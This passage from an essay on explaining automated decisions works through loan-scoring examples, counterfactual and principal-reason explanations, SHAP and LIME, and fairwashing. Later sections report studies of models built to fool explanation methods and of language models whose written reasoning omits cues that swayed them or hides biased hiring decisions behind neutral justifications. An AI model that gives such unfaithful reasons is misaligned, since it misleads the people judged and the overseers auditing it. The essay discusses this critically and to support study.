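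A challenge also needs someone who can respond to it. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), which draws on administrative law, raises the question of whether a review by algorithm would produce the same decision. It will if the bank runs the same file through the same model. The reviewer therefore needs to be able to consider new evidence or question the rule, and needs the authority to change the result.

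Alfrink and colleagues (2022) want AI systems to be open to human intervention during design and development as well as after a decision. The passengers on the 737 MAX could never have appealed, so someone acting for them would have had to contest the software before they boarded, during its design or once the aircraft was in service.

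## What a satisfactory explanation contains

In April 2018 the Artificial Intelligence Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, published *AI in the UK ready willing and able*. The committee said it was unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system can generate "a full and satisfactory explanation for the decisions it will take". It was willing to delay the use of deep neural networks for particular purposes if they could not yet do this. According to *To Lead in AI, House of Lords Urges UK to stay nimble*, a summary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, ministers replied that too much emphasis on transparency might deter the development of deep learning.

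The committee did not define "satisfactory", but it expected explanations to vary with the audience. The owner of a self-driving car may want to know why it took a particular route, while someone investigating a crash needs far more detail. The statistician David Spiegelhalter told the committee that giving "everybody everything" could be unhelpful, and that people need information they can get hold of, understand to some extent and criticise. On this view, a full explanation can be unsatisfactory. For example, a rejected applicant could not use a printout of every number in a bank's model.

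### Naming what made a difference

Taylor gives a more definite answer, starting with two claims about explanation that she considers fairly uncontroversial. The first is that a good explanation suits its context. If someone steals a car, an engineer may want to know what forces broke the window, but a friend of the thief wants to know why he did it. The second is that people can at least partly explain an event by naming something that made a difference to it. A thrown rock explains a broken window because the window would not have broken without it.

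Context depends on why people want explanations, and Taylor thinks they have good reasons to want automated decisions explained. Explanations add transparency, which helps people judge whether the decisions are fair, protect their own autonomy and notice wider social harm. On her account, a satisfactory explanation names factors that made a difference to the decision in a way that serves the purpose of the person asking, so no single explanation has to serve every purpose.

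An explanation can protect someone's autonomy even if she cannot change the outcome. A woman who learns that her health insurer turned her down because of an existing condition can look for another insurer or vote for a different healthcare system. If she learns instead that the decision was made by lottery, she at least knows there was nothing she could have done.

Judging fairness or social harm often takes a more detailed explanation. Taylor imagines that YouTube recommends a conspiracy video to someone because it resembles videos he has already watched. In a fuller explanation, the resemblance matters because he watches conspiracy videos, and people who watch those are more likely than others to binge. Similarity makes the difference in both explanations, but only the fuller one gives him grounds to object. Taylor's mortgage applicant likewise lacks grounds to object until she learns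 why loan history counts.

### Why Taylor turns to outcomes

Taylor doubts that people can get such explanations from automated systems, because in a complex system it may be impossible to find out reliably what made the difference. She doesn't think it is enough for an explanation to exist in principle if no actual person can reach it, because explanations are supposed to help actual people.

Taylor also does not think a program has reasons of its own. An applicant could look for the reasons for a decision in the engineer, the bank or society at large. Taylor accepts that a system may reflect the reasons of the company that uses it, but the company often keeps those secret.

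Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich or makes a racist sentencing policy worse, she thinks people have enough reason to object without finding out how it produced the result. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face and not on what goes on in a misogynist's mind. Taylor admits it is unclear how well focusing on outcomes would serve fairness or autonomy.

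Outcome figures probably serve autonomy badly because, like the audits Vaassen discusses, they give a refused applicant nothing to act on. Taylor's argument about reasons also proves less than it appears to. People at the bank chose what to predict, which facts to collect and where to put the pass mark, and they presumably had reasons. If the bank keeps those reasons to itself, a rule requiring disclosure could fix the problem, and Taylor agrees that people could reasonably ask a company for its reasons if it became more open. So the reasons are impossible to get only if the applicant has to get them from the model.

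### A loan model with nothing hidden

Removing the opacity altogether makes it easier to see what else an explanation needs. Suppose a bank uses this formula and publishes it:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 5 × years at current address

Income and debt are in thousands, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 60. An applicant earns 34, owes 10 and has lived at her address for 3 years. She scores 68 − 30 + 15 = 53, which is 7 points short, so the bank refuses her.

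Neither secrecy nor complexity is the reason for anything she does not know about this decision. But the bank's staff could still write her several quite different letters explaining it, all of them true.

### The smallest change that would have passed

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way. The best-known argument for such explanations is Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In their example, a bank tells someone who earns £30,000 that it would have offered him a loan if he had earned £45,000. They want operators to give these explanations for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not a person was involved in making them. They expect the explanations to help people understand a decision, find grounds to contest it and see what to change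 to get a different one. The operator only has to try different inputs, so nobody needs to understand how the model works internally.

The applicant is 7 points short and each thousand of income is worth 2 points, so she would have passed with an income of 37.5. She would also have passed with a debt of about 7.7, or after 4.4 years at her address.

These explanations fit the way people usually ask for them. The computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed research from philosophy and psychology in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) and concluded that explanations are *contrastive*. Someone who asks why something happened generally wants to know why it happened instead of something else, and the right answer depends on which alternative she has in mind. Suppose the applicant's colleague has the same income and debt, has lived at his address for 5 years, and got the loan with a score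 of 63. If she asks why the bank refused her and not him, the answer is her 3 years at the address. Her income is irrelevant to that question, although a higher income would have got her the loan.

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) puts counterfactual explanations in this contrastive form, in which a result follows because some value was 75,000 rather than 85,000. Its definition also includes values that must stay the same. This is useful because an applicant who knows only what to change may change something else she should have left alone.

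The bank has three true counterfactuals and must choose which to send. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) shows that this difficulty is general. It divides counterfactual explanations into necessary reasons, which are short but may not exist, and sufficient reasons, which always exist but can be very numerous. In the loan model, no single fact has to change, because changing any one of the three would be enough, as would countless combinations of smaller changes.

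Wachter and colleagues prefer the change that keeps the applicant closest to her actual circumstances. But closeness needs a common scale for thousands of pounds and years. In their experiments they got the neatest results by dividing each change by how much that fact usually varies:

distance = sum over all facts of |new value − old value| ÷ MAD

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance between people's values and the middle value. Suppose that among the bank's customers this is 10 for income, 4 for debt and 2 for years. The income change then has a distance of 3.5 ÷ 10 = 0.35, compared with 0.58 for debt and 0.70 for years, so the bank advises her to earn more. A competitor uses the same formula, but its customers vary less in income and more in housing history, so its MADs are 4, 4 and 7. The distances are then 0.88, 0.58 and 0.20, and the competitor advises her to stay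 where she is. Her score is the same at both banks, but the advice differs because the banks have different customers.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) raise this objection, among others, in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. They think a better scale would reflect how much money, time or effort each change would take the applicant. But that varies from person to person, and the bank does not know her circumstances. If she has savings, she could repay 2,400 this afternoon.

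In The Conversation, a philosopher made a different complaint, that counterfactuals provide only correlations. He thinks a bank that varies an applicant's income and watches the score can say that the two go together, but not that low income caused the refusal. This seems too strong as a claim about the score, because raising the income in the formula does raise the score, and a bank that changes one input while keeping the rest fixed is running an experiment. The complaint is much more convincing as a claim about the applicant, since nothing in the formula shows that a higher income would make her more likely to repay.

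Counterfactuals can also expose a rule that should not exist. Wachter and colleagues tested their method on a model that scored law students from their college grades, law school admission test result and race. One Black student would have had an average score if the test result had been 33.5 instead of 28 and the student had been White. The method revealed the effect of race because Wachter and colleagues had let race vary along with everything else. If they had searched only for changes that a student could make, they would have recommended a better test result and missed the discrimination.

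### What counted most against her

Lenders in the United States have long had to tell rejected applicants the *principal reasons* for the decision. Barocas and colleagues group these reasons with counterfactual explanations as "feature-highlighting explanations", because both name a few facts and leave out the rest.

A principal reason is roughly a fact that weighed heavily against the applicant, but how heavily it weighed can be judged only by comparing the applicant with other people. Official guidance on the American rules suggests that the lender look at how far the applicant's points on each factor fall below the average, either for people who only just passed or for all applicants. Another natural comparison is with the average approved applicant.

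Suppose the bank approves half of its applicants and the groups have the average income, debt and years shown in brackets below. The other columns show how many points the applicant gains or loses on each factor compared with each group.

| Comparison group | Income | Debt | Years at address | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average approved applicant (45, 6, 6) | −22 | −12 | −15 | Income |
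| Average of all applicants (38, 9, 5.5) | −8 | −3 | −12.5 | Years at address |
| Average applicant who just passes (36, 8, 2.4) | −4 | −6 | +3 | Debt |

The bank could truthfully give any of the three facts as the main reason for the refusal. Her time at the address counts most against her in one comparison and in her favour in another. The two methods in the official guidance give different results here, so a bank that follows the guidance can still choose whether to cite her debt or her years at the address. Barocas and colleagues say it isn't clear that firms use either method.

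This choice gives the bank power over her. If its managers would rather not discuss why they count years at an address, they can compare her with people who only just passed, and she will receive a letter about her debts instead. The letter is accurate, but she can't tell that the bank chose the comparison to suit itself. Barocas and colleagues want the law to require lenders, at a minimum, to disclose how they produce explanations. Ideally, the bank would also have to choose its method before it sees any applicant's results.

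Principal reasons can be less useful than counterfactuals to someone who wants to apply again. The American guidance allows a letter to cite "length of residence" without adding that it was too short, so the applicant may not learn which way to change, and she won't learn by how much.

But principal reasons can show which factors mattered most, which counterfactuals can hide. Imagine that a parole board uses a risk score, and that a prisoner is 2 points over the limit. His age at first arrest contributed 30 points, and an unfinished training course contributed 3. The counterfactual explanation is that he would have been under the limit if he had finished the course. This is true, but he could easily think the course was the main reason he was kept in prison, when the main reason was that he was first arrested as a boy. Barocas and colleagues worry about this because people often can't see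 that they have grounds to object until they know they were judged on things they could not control.

Principal reasons and counterfactuals can both be seen as respecting a loan applicant's autonomy, but in different ways. Principal reasons, the main factors behind the decision, resemble a justification, which she should have because the decision was about her. Counterfactuals give her practical advice by showing what change would have led to a different decision. If the bank gives her only one kind, it decides for her which she needs.

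### Giving her the rule

The bank could avoid the choice by sending her the formula with her own figures in it. This is a *rule-based explanation*, which states the rule and shows that the case falls under it. Early AI programs often produced such explanations because people had written their rules by hand. Wachter and colleagues quote a program's justification for a tax cut, which lists high inflation and a trade deficit as the conditions for the cut and states that both are present.

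With the formula, she can work out things that no short list of counterfactuals would include. Suppose she has no savings but can repay 100 a month. Paying off enough debt to pass would take about two years, and waiting until she has been at her address for 4.4 years would take about 17 months. If she repays debt while staying at her address, she gains about 0.7 points a month and passes after 10 months. She can also check the bank's arithmetic and see that her marital status did not affect the score.

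Banks worry that applicants would game a published formula. For example, an applicant might give her parents' address, where she has officially lived for 20 years, and gain 85 points without becoming any more likely to repay.

Counterfactuals can reveal a simple model, even though a bank may hope they will help people while keeping it secret. If the applicant knows that the score is a weighted sum, she can compare the three changes that would each have made up the shortfall, which were 3.5 of income, 2.33 of debt and 1.4 years. The weights must therefore be in the ratio 2 to 3 to 5, and she can use her own figures to work out the pass mark on the same scale, which gives her the whole rule. Reconstructing a complex model would take many more counterfactuals, but Barocas and colleagues think the risk is real enough that firms are unlikely to give applicants much freedom to explore.

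A published rule is also less useful the harder it is to apply. The applicant can do the calculation with three numbers but not with three thousand. If a bank sent her a simplified rule instead of the real one, the explanation might not be true.

### Why should an address count?

She now knows exactly how the bank decided, but not why having moved house three years ago should count against a borrower. The counterfactuals, the principal reasons and the formula wouldn't help her with this, because none of them gives a reason for the rule.

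She needs a normative explanation for that. The bank might write that it wants to lend to people who will repay, that borrowers who moved recently have defaulted more often, and that the difference is large enough to justify some inconvenience to people who move. Unlike the formula, this is an argument, and other people can check each step.

Suppose an auditor looks at 1,000 past loans. Of the 500 borrowers who had moved recently, 56 defaulted (about 11 percent), compared with 29 of the 500 who had not (about 6 percent). This gap disappears once the auditor takes account of who owned a home. The recent movers included 400 renters and 100 homeowners, while the others included 100 renters and 400 homeowners. In both groups, 13 percent of renters and 4 percent of homeowners defaulted. The bank had been marking people down for renting, and also marking down homeowners who had recently moved.

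The bank might still defend its rule by saying that it does not record home ownership and that years at an address are the best substitute it has. The applicant could reply that the bank could simply ask people whether they own their homes. They might never agree, but they would be arguing about the rule, which they could not have done with the formula alone. She could also object for reasons unrelated to prediction. Someone who moved to escape a violent partner might think it wrong to hold the move against her, even if the figures supported the bank.

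Normative explanations are also incomplete, because they give poor practical advice. An applicant who accepts the bank's whole argument still doesn't know that she needs 7 more points, so she needs a causal explanation as well as a normative one.

### When good advice fails

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, argue that recourse is a "modally robust" good, meaning one that benefits people dependably across many possible circumstances. Friendship is an example, since a good friend would stay your friend even if you lost your job. Likewise, an applicant lacks real recourse if she can get a refusal reversed only because her circumstances happen to be convenient. They argue that recourse helps people plan their lives and trust institutions, and they are particularly concerned with the worst off.

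Much of the technical work grew out of counterfactual explanations, as *From Explanation to Recommendation* (2022) points out. Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu (2019) studied models that, like the bank's, add up weighted facts. They looked for changes that people could actually make, which excludes becoming younger. Sometimes there are none. If a prisoner's age at first arrest puts him over the limit whatever else he does, he has no recourse, and this may be the most important thing for him to know.

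Advice that is possible to follow can still fail. Suppose the applicant learns that an income of 37.5 would have been enough. She finds a job in another city that pays 40, moves there and applies again. Her score is now 80 − 30 + 0 = 50, which is lower than before even though she did more than the bank asked, because moving reset her years at the address to zero.

A counterfactual assumes that one fact changes while the others stay the same, but people change facts indirectly, by taking a job, selling a car or moving in with a relative, and each of these may change several facts at once. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a borrower who changes jobs for higher pay and has his length of employment reset to zero. Sometimes changing several facts at once helps. If the applicant stays in her job for a year and gets a rise of 1, she scores 70 − 30 + 20 = 60 and passes, although her income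 is well short of 37.5.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera therefore argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) that an operator should recommend actions instead of reporting the nearest set of facts that would have passed, which requires a causal model of how one fact affects another. Wachter and colleagues knew that their advice could fail when facts affect one another, but thought accurate causal models too difficult to build and explain to the public. They point out that counterfactuals can still show which facts mattered to the past decision, which a person needs to know to look for mistakes in her file. This is a fair defence of using counterfactuals to contest a decision, but it does not solve the problem of advising people on what to do next.

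The advice in an explanation can also go out of date. If the applicant waits 17 months to reach 4.4 years at her address, as the letter suggested, the bank may refuse her again because it has since retrained its model and raised the pass mark to 65. Wachter and colleagues suggest that operators could freeze the model for people who have received such advice, or promise by contract to approve them if they meet the terms within a fixed period. A bank that won't make any promise should at least warn her that the requirements may change.

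Explanations of more complicated models can mislead in other ways. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that rates people with two to four years in the same job as good risks, but not those with five or more. A borrower who follows advice to stay in his job a little longer might stay too long. Lenders also set interest rates. An applicant who learns how to reach 60 points may not realise that a score of 80 would halve her rate, and a bank that profits from expensive loans has little reason to tell her.

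An explanation can also affect her decisions about things other than loans. She might turn down a job with better health insurance because a letter made her think that staying put was sensible. The bank could give better advice if it knew about her health, family and plans, but few people want their bank to know all that. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, since the bank would have to invade her privacy to respect her choices. They note that people give their lawyers this kind of information, but that lawyers have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests. Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a similar duty for institutions that explain their decisions.

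### A checklist

An explanation that does all its work in one setting may do little in another. A prisoner with no recourse gains most from the reasons for the rule, because arguing about the rule is all that is left to him. Advice about what to change is no use to the families of the 737 MAX passengers. Even so, these six tests apply to most decisions about individuals, including the refused loan:

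- The explanation is true. Every fact in the letter counted in this decision as the letter describes, and the bank did not pick its comparison group to steer her away from an awkward subject.
- It is intelligible to her. She should be able to work out from it what would happen if one of her figures changed, which is a better test than asking whether she found the letter clear.
- It is specific to her case and includes the figures the bank used. If her debt is really 6 and the bank recorded 10, her score should have been 65, and she can discover this only if she sees the 10.
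- She can use it. The letter should cover changes she could realistically make, facts that she must not let slip in the meantime and how long the offer will stand. If there is nothing she can do, the bank should tell her so.
- It includes the reasons for the rule. The bank should set out why years at an address count, with enough evidence for an auditor or an advocate to check.
- It is open to reply. The anthropologist Rigillo, in *AI Must Explain Itself*, imagines a refused applicant who learns that he needs to earn more, and asks what he could do if his income and job stayed the same. It turns out that he could repay two other loans. He got a useful answer because he could ask a second question. The loan applicant needs that chance too, and if her question is why her address should matter at all, she needs to put it to someone who can change the rule.

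## Whether an explanation can be true of an opaque system

The bank with the published formula could write a true letter, because anyone could check it against the formula. Suppose the bank replaces the formula with a large neural network, and even its engineers cannot follow how the network gets from an applicant's details to a score. If nobody can truthfully tell her why the network refused her, a duty to explain seems to leave the bank with a choice between giving up the network and sending her a plausible story. Anyone who defends the duty without wanting to ban the network has to find something true that the bank could tell her.

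How much the bank can tell her depends on the kind of opacity. Here even the bank's own engineers don't know the reasons, so the problem is not secrecy. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller 2025) calls this *standard* opacity and distinguishes it from *deep* opacity, which no expert could ever remove. Müller argues that people cannot justify a judgment under opacity, which makes deep opacity the most serious kind. But his examples of deep opacity concern data, such as whether somebody could one day identify a person by combining an anonymous dataset with another one. A refused loan is a case of standard opacity, because the network has already scored the applicant, and the bank has her inputs and can rerun it as often as it likes.

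The bank can always make some true statements about the network, because the queries that Freiesleben and colleagues propose return its real answer to a changed file. The bank can't find out in the same way how much each fact counted towards the refusal, which post-hoc methods try to estimate.

### How the methods work

The bank's old formula was *additive*, meaning that the points for each fact did not depend on the other facts. LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known post-hoc methods, describe any model as if it were additive around a single case.

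LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's file, runs them through the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights in the sum are the explanation. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write its goal as choosing the sum *g* that minimises

Σ π(*x′*) · [*f*(*x′*) − *g*(*x′*)]² + Ω(*g*)

Here *f* is the bank's model and *x′* is an altered copy of her file. The term π(*x′*) gives more weight to copies closer to the real file, and Ω(*g*) penalises sums with many terms.

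SHAP uses a rule from game theory for sharing out winnings among players. It starts from typical values, replaces them one at a time with the applicant's own, and records how much the score changes each time. These changes can depend on the order of replacement, so SHAP credits each fact with its average effect over the possible orders. The credits always add up to the difference between her score and the average score.

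A *surrogate model* is a simple model, such as a short list of yes-or-no questions, trained to reproduce a complicated model's decisions. People read the simple model to explain the whole system instead of one case.

Additive explanations can mislead when the model itself is not additive. Suppose a model puts the risk of default at 50 percent for part-time workers with no savings and at 10 percent for everyone else. The bank refuses anyone above 20 percent. An applicant with a part-time job and no savings could get the loan by changing either fact.

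Suppose SHAP compares her with a full-time worker who has savings. If it adds the part-time job first, the risk stays at 10 percent, and the lack of savings then adds 40 points. If it adds the lack of savings first, the job then adds all 40. SHAP therefore assigns 20 points to each, and she could easily conclude that building up savings would lower her risk only to 30 percent, not 10.

Suppose a different model gives 50 percent to anyone who has a part-time job or no savings. Whichever fact SHAP adds first accounts for all 40 points, so each fact again averages 20. But changing only one of them would leave her at 50 percent.

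| | Model 1: high risk only if both facts apply | Model 2: high risk if either fact applies |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP credits | 20 and 20 | 20 and 20 |
| LIME weights, wide neighbourhood | 20 and 20 | 20 and 20 |
| LIME weights, narrow neighbourhood | 40 and 40 | 0 and 0 |
| Her risk if she changes one fact | 10 percent | 50 percent |

LIME's explanation depends on how much weight it gives to cases that differ from hers. The wide version weights all four combinations of the two facts equally and gives the same explanation for both models. The narrow version leaves out the combination in which both facts differ from hers. It correctly shows the effect of changing either fact alone, but under the second model she would read that neither fact had anything to do with her refusal.

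A surrogate can be wrong about the people who need an explanation. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 applicants work part-time, 300 have no savings and 60 are in both groups, and the bank uses the first model, which refuses only those 60. A surrogate that can use only one of these facts is most accurate if it approves everybody. It then agrees with the bank's model on 94 percent of applicants but is wrong about every person the bank refused. A surrogate that used both facts would match the bank's model on every applicant, but a real network may combine hundreds of facts.

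### Explanations that disagree

Explanation methods that simplify a system in different ways can give different reasons for the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often run into such disagreements. One had seen a method treat a bankruptcy as a reason for a loan denial while another method treated it as a reason against.

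Krishna's team compared six explanation methods on several kinds of data, including 1,000 German loan applicants and the records behind COMPAS, the reoffending tool. They trained a neural network on seven facts about each COMPAS defendant. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of those facts ran in opposite directions for some defendants. Disagreement was worse on the German loan data, which has 20 facts per person, and neural networks produced at least as much of it as simple weighted sums did. However, LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images. In a follow-up study, about 25 people compared pairs of explanations. In 86 percent of the responses, they either settled disagreements arbitrarily, such as by picking a favourite method, or had no way to settle them.

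More recent work on credit supports the same conclusion. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a complex model on 32,581 loan applications and found that SHAP and LIME shared 80 percent of their ten most important features. But the model has only 17 inputs, so two lists of ten drawn at random would share about 59 percent. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.43, too weak to rule out chance.

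Methods can disagree without all being wrong, because they may measure different things, as the wide and narrow versions of LIME do. When they do disagree, whoever chooses the method has some control over the reasons given. An engineer looking for a bug in her own model has no motive to choose a flattering explanation, but a bank answering a complaint does, and it can choose a method just as it could choose a comparison group for its principal reasons.

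### Models built to look fair

A dishonest operator could go further and design the model around the explanation method. Slack's team noted that the altered files LIME and SHAP use often look nothing like real people's, because the methods add random noise to every entry or mix one person's facts with other people's. So they built models that detect these files and treat them differently. On real COMPAS records, their model rated every African American defendant as high risk and everyone else as low risk, but on files that looked artificial, it used a harmless, made-up feature.

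LIME then ranked the harmless feature first for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP did so for 84 percent. When the disguise combined two harmless features, race stayed out of first place in SHAP's ranking for only 67 percent of defendants. A similar model that judged German loan applicants purely by gender concealed this in 91 percent of LIME's explanations and 85 percent of SHAP's.

The disguised model built to deceive SHAP made the same decisions as the openly racist model for only 91 percent of real defendants. Other researchers have since looked for defences, as in *SHLIME* (2025). But a clean report from LIME or SHAP does not prove that a model is fair.

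An operator may not even need to alter the model. Slack and colleagues describe work by Aïvodji and colleagues, also from 2019, showing that post-hoc explanations can *fairwash* an unfair model by making its decisions look reasonable. Suppose a bank refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants because they lack savings and another 20 because of where they live. A surrogate that uses only savings matches 98 percent of the bank's decisions. The bank could truthfully advertise that figure, even though the surrogate is wrong about the 20 people refused because of where they live, who have the best grounds for complaint.

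None of this shows that banks do such things, but it does support Krishnan's view that people can find bias by looking at outcomes. The disguised COMPAS model still discriminated against real defendants, so an auditor who ignored the explanations and compared its ratings by race would have found the bias. But a particular borrower could not learn from such a comparison whether her refusal was one of the 20.

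### When a language model writes the letter

SHAP's output is a list of numbers that few applicants could use, so some developers have a language model turn it into prose. Pratama and Tseng gave a small model each applicant's details and the four facts that mattered most in the case, marked to show whether each raised or lowered the risk. They told it to name at least three facts and describe how they changed the risk. In one case that they checked, the text described three of the four facts as raising the applicant's risk, although the calculations showed that they lowered it. If she had relied on that text, she would have tried to fix things that were already helping her. This is a single case, from a model with only 2.7 billion parameters, so we can't tell from it how often such mistakes happen.

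Pratama and Tseng partly blame unstable attributions, because income raised the calculated risk for about half of applicants and lowered it for the other half. That split is roughly what one should expect if SHAP compares people with an average, since an above-average income should usually lower the risk and a below-average one should usually raise it. A letter writer therefore has to check the direction of the effect for each applicant, and somebody should compare the finished letter with the numbers.

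An explanation can be true and still not help the person who receives it. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) tested how 20 language models explained refusals by systems with exact, known rules, including three sets of American benefit rules. In one case, a family applied for public housing with assets above the $100,000 limit. They also owned a suitable home, which ruled them out by itself. A model's explanation mentioned only the assets. If the family had reduced their assets and reapplied, the agency would have refused them again because of the home.

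Real systems can behave like the second model in the table. Among explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37 percent named nothing the person could change to get approval. For refusals that had several reasons, the strongest commercial models named enough for the person to get approval in 92 to 99 percent of cases, while the weakest open model did so in 23 percent. Asking for every rule that applied also helped many of the weaker models. When Arunkumar V asked other language models to judge whether the stated reasons were correct, they passed nearly all of the explanations. A strong model could identify the bad ones when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

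A bank that can't see inside its network can still test the advice in its letter to a rejected applicant. It can make the recommended changes to the applicant's file, run the new file through the network and see whether it is approved.

### When a language model makes the decision

The problem is harder if a language model screens the applicants itself and then writes its own reasons. Researchers test such reasons by adding a cue that influences the model's answer and checking whether its text mentions the cue. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this approach to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the step-by-step reasoning did not mention them.

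In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working only 25 percent of the time, and in DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. Young then ran the test on 12 open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to run. The rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, and a model's developer and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

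Young also searched for keywords and found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' working but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. This doesn't establish his inference that the models suppress what they recognise, because a short answer leaves out most of the working anyway. The gap still matters to an applicant, because the bank would probably send her the answer and keep the working. The rates are also rough, since Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

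*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions without planted hints, though less of it in models trained to reason at length. The hiring tests in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) are closer to the decisions at issue here. Models inferred candidates' race from details such as a degree from Morehouse College, most of whose students are Black, and their decisions were biased. Their written reasoning consistently justified those decisions in neutral-sounding terms. A candidate rejected because of this bias who asked for the model's reasons would have received a false explanation that sounded neutral.

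Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer the best evidence on the other side. They argue that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. They had 18 models decide cases such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked other models to predict the decision on a slightly different patient, with and without the first model's explanation. They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

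share of possible gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 78 percent with it, the explanation eliminates 8 ÷ 30, or about 27 percent, of the errors. For the 18 models, this share was between 11 and 37 percent. The models' own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

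But 5 to 15 percent of the explanations misled every predictor. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and gave the principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. Although such failures did not mainly involve sex or race, in a task about predicting income they occurred more often when the two cases differed in education or occupation, which Mayne and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of describing complicated reasoning.

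An average gain helps a developer who wants to understand a model in general, but it is less reassuring to someone with a right to an explanation of her own case. If the lower rate of 5 percent carried over to loans, a bank that explained 10,000 refusals would mislead 500 people, and neither the bank nor the applicants would know which people had been misled.

Testing a stated reason on her own file would help an applicant judge whether it is true. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose between possible quiz answers and say what was missing from one they had rejected. He then added the missing fact and asked again. In one of his three setups, this changed the choice significantly more than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but not in the other two. About a third of the specific complaints were about facts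 the model had already been given. Because the study used quiz questions and weak models, its numbers would not carry over to lending, but its method would. An applicant refused a loan for lack of proof of income could send the proof and see whether the decision changes.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises the further difficulty that asking a model to explain its decision may change the decision. A bank would have to ask for reasons with every decision, because reasons requested only after a complaint may explain a different decision from the one the model originally made.

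### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also bypass the model's stated reasons and examine its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one system to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from those words alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the description scores (Anthropic, *Natural language autoencoders*).

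This gives researchers a check that ordinary self-explanations lack. But *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a post on a personal blog, notes that a description can be good enough to rebuild the numbers and still contain false claims, and that the descriptions depend on which layer of the network researchers examine. In some examples, researchers edited a description and the model's output changed, so the text had captured something that affected the output, though far from everything. If a description mentioned an applicant's neighbourhood, an auditor would have good reason to change the neighbourhood and run the file again, but the bank could not simply copy the description into its letter to her.

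Inspection is already more useful for protecting applicants as a group. In the hiring tests, altering the models' internal workings significantly reduced the bias and changed average acceptance rates in unbiased settings by at most 1.8 percent. A developer could make this change without learning why the model rejected a particular candidate.

### Using a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. According to Slack's team, she thinks that post-hoc explanations may not be faithful to the model and that they show correlations rather than how it computed its answer.

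She argues that if a readable surrogate agrees with the opaque model on every applicant, the bank can use the surrogate and lose nothing. If it disagrees on some, those applicants get a false explanation. In the fairwashing example, the surrogate agreed with the model on 98 percent of applicants, and a bank that used it to make the decisions would have given the 20 people their loans.

A bank can keep an interpretable model secret, and a readable rule about addresses can still disadvantage renters. The MCAS flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX had no learned model, and two of the aircraft still crashed. Interpretable models are often not a serious alternative to opaque ones for text and images. They are more promising for loans and parole, because those decisions usually rest on a table of facts about each person.

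The main objection to readable models is that they make more mistakes, which is why Cordasco and Véliz's trade-off matters. The evidence on how many more is mixed. Pratama and Tseng write that in earlier credit studies, complex models beat a standard weighted-sum model by a margin that was "material but not overwhelming". Buijsman's four studies found no clear relation between accuracy and explainability.

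Pratama and Tseng's own results show that added complexity can improve a model's benchmark score with little practical benefit to a lender. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, their combination of five models assigned the defaulter the higher risk 95.4 percent of the time, compared with 94.0 percent for the best single model, a statistically significant improvement. But of 1,422 defaults in the test data, the combined model caught only six more than a tuned random forest, and it reduced the cost of errors by less than 2 percent. A random forest averages many decision trees and is also hard to read, so the comparison doesn't show how well Rudin's alternative would perform.

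A bank could find out how many more errors a readable model would make by fitting the best one it can to the same past loans. If the readable model misses six more defaults out of 1,422, the bank will struggle to justify a model it can't truthfully explain. If it misses 200 more, other borrowers would pay for the applicant's explanation through higher interest rates. The bank would then have a better case for keeping the network, but it should tell the applicant only what it can check. It can give her the facts it used and the changes to her file that reversed the decision when it ran the model again, and it should admit that it doesn't know how much each fact counted.

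## Who must give the reasons

A bank needs a person to give an applicant its reasons, even if it tells her only what it can check. A program could send her an entirely accurate letter that no employee has read, but a program can't owe her anything, and somebody has to read her reply if she writes back that the bank has recorded the wrong debt.

### "Failure to cooperate"

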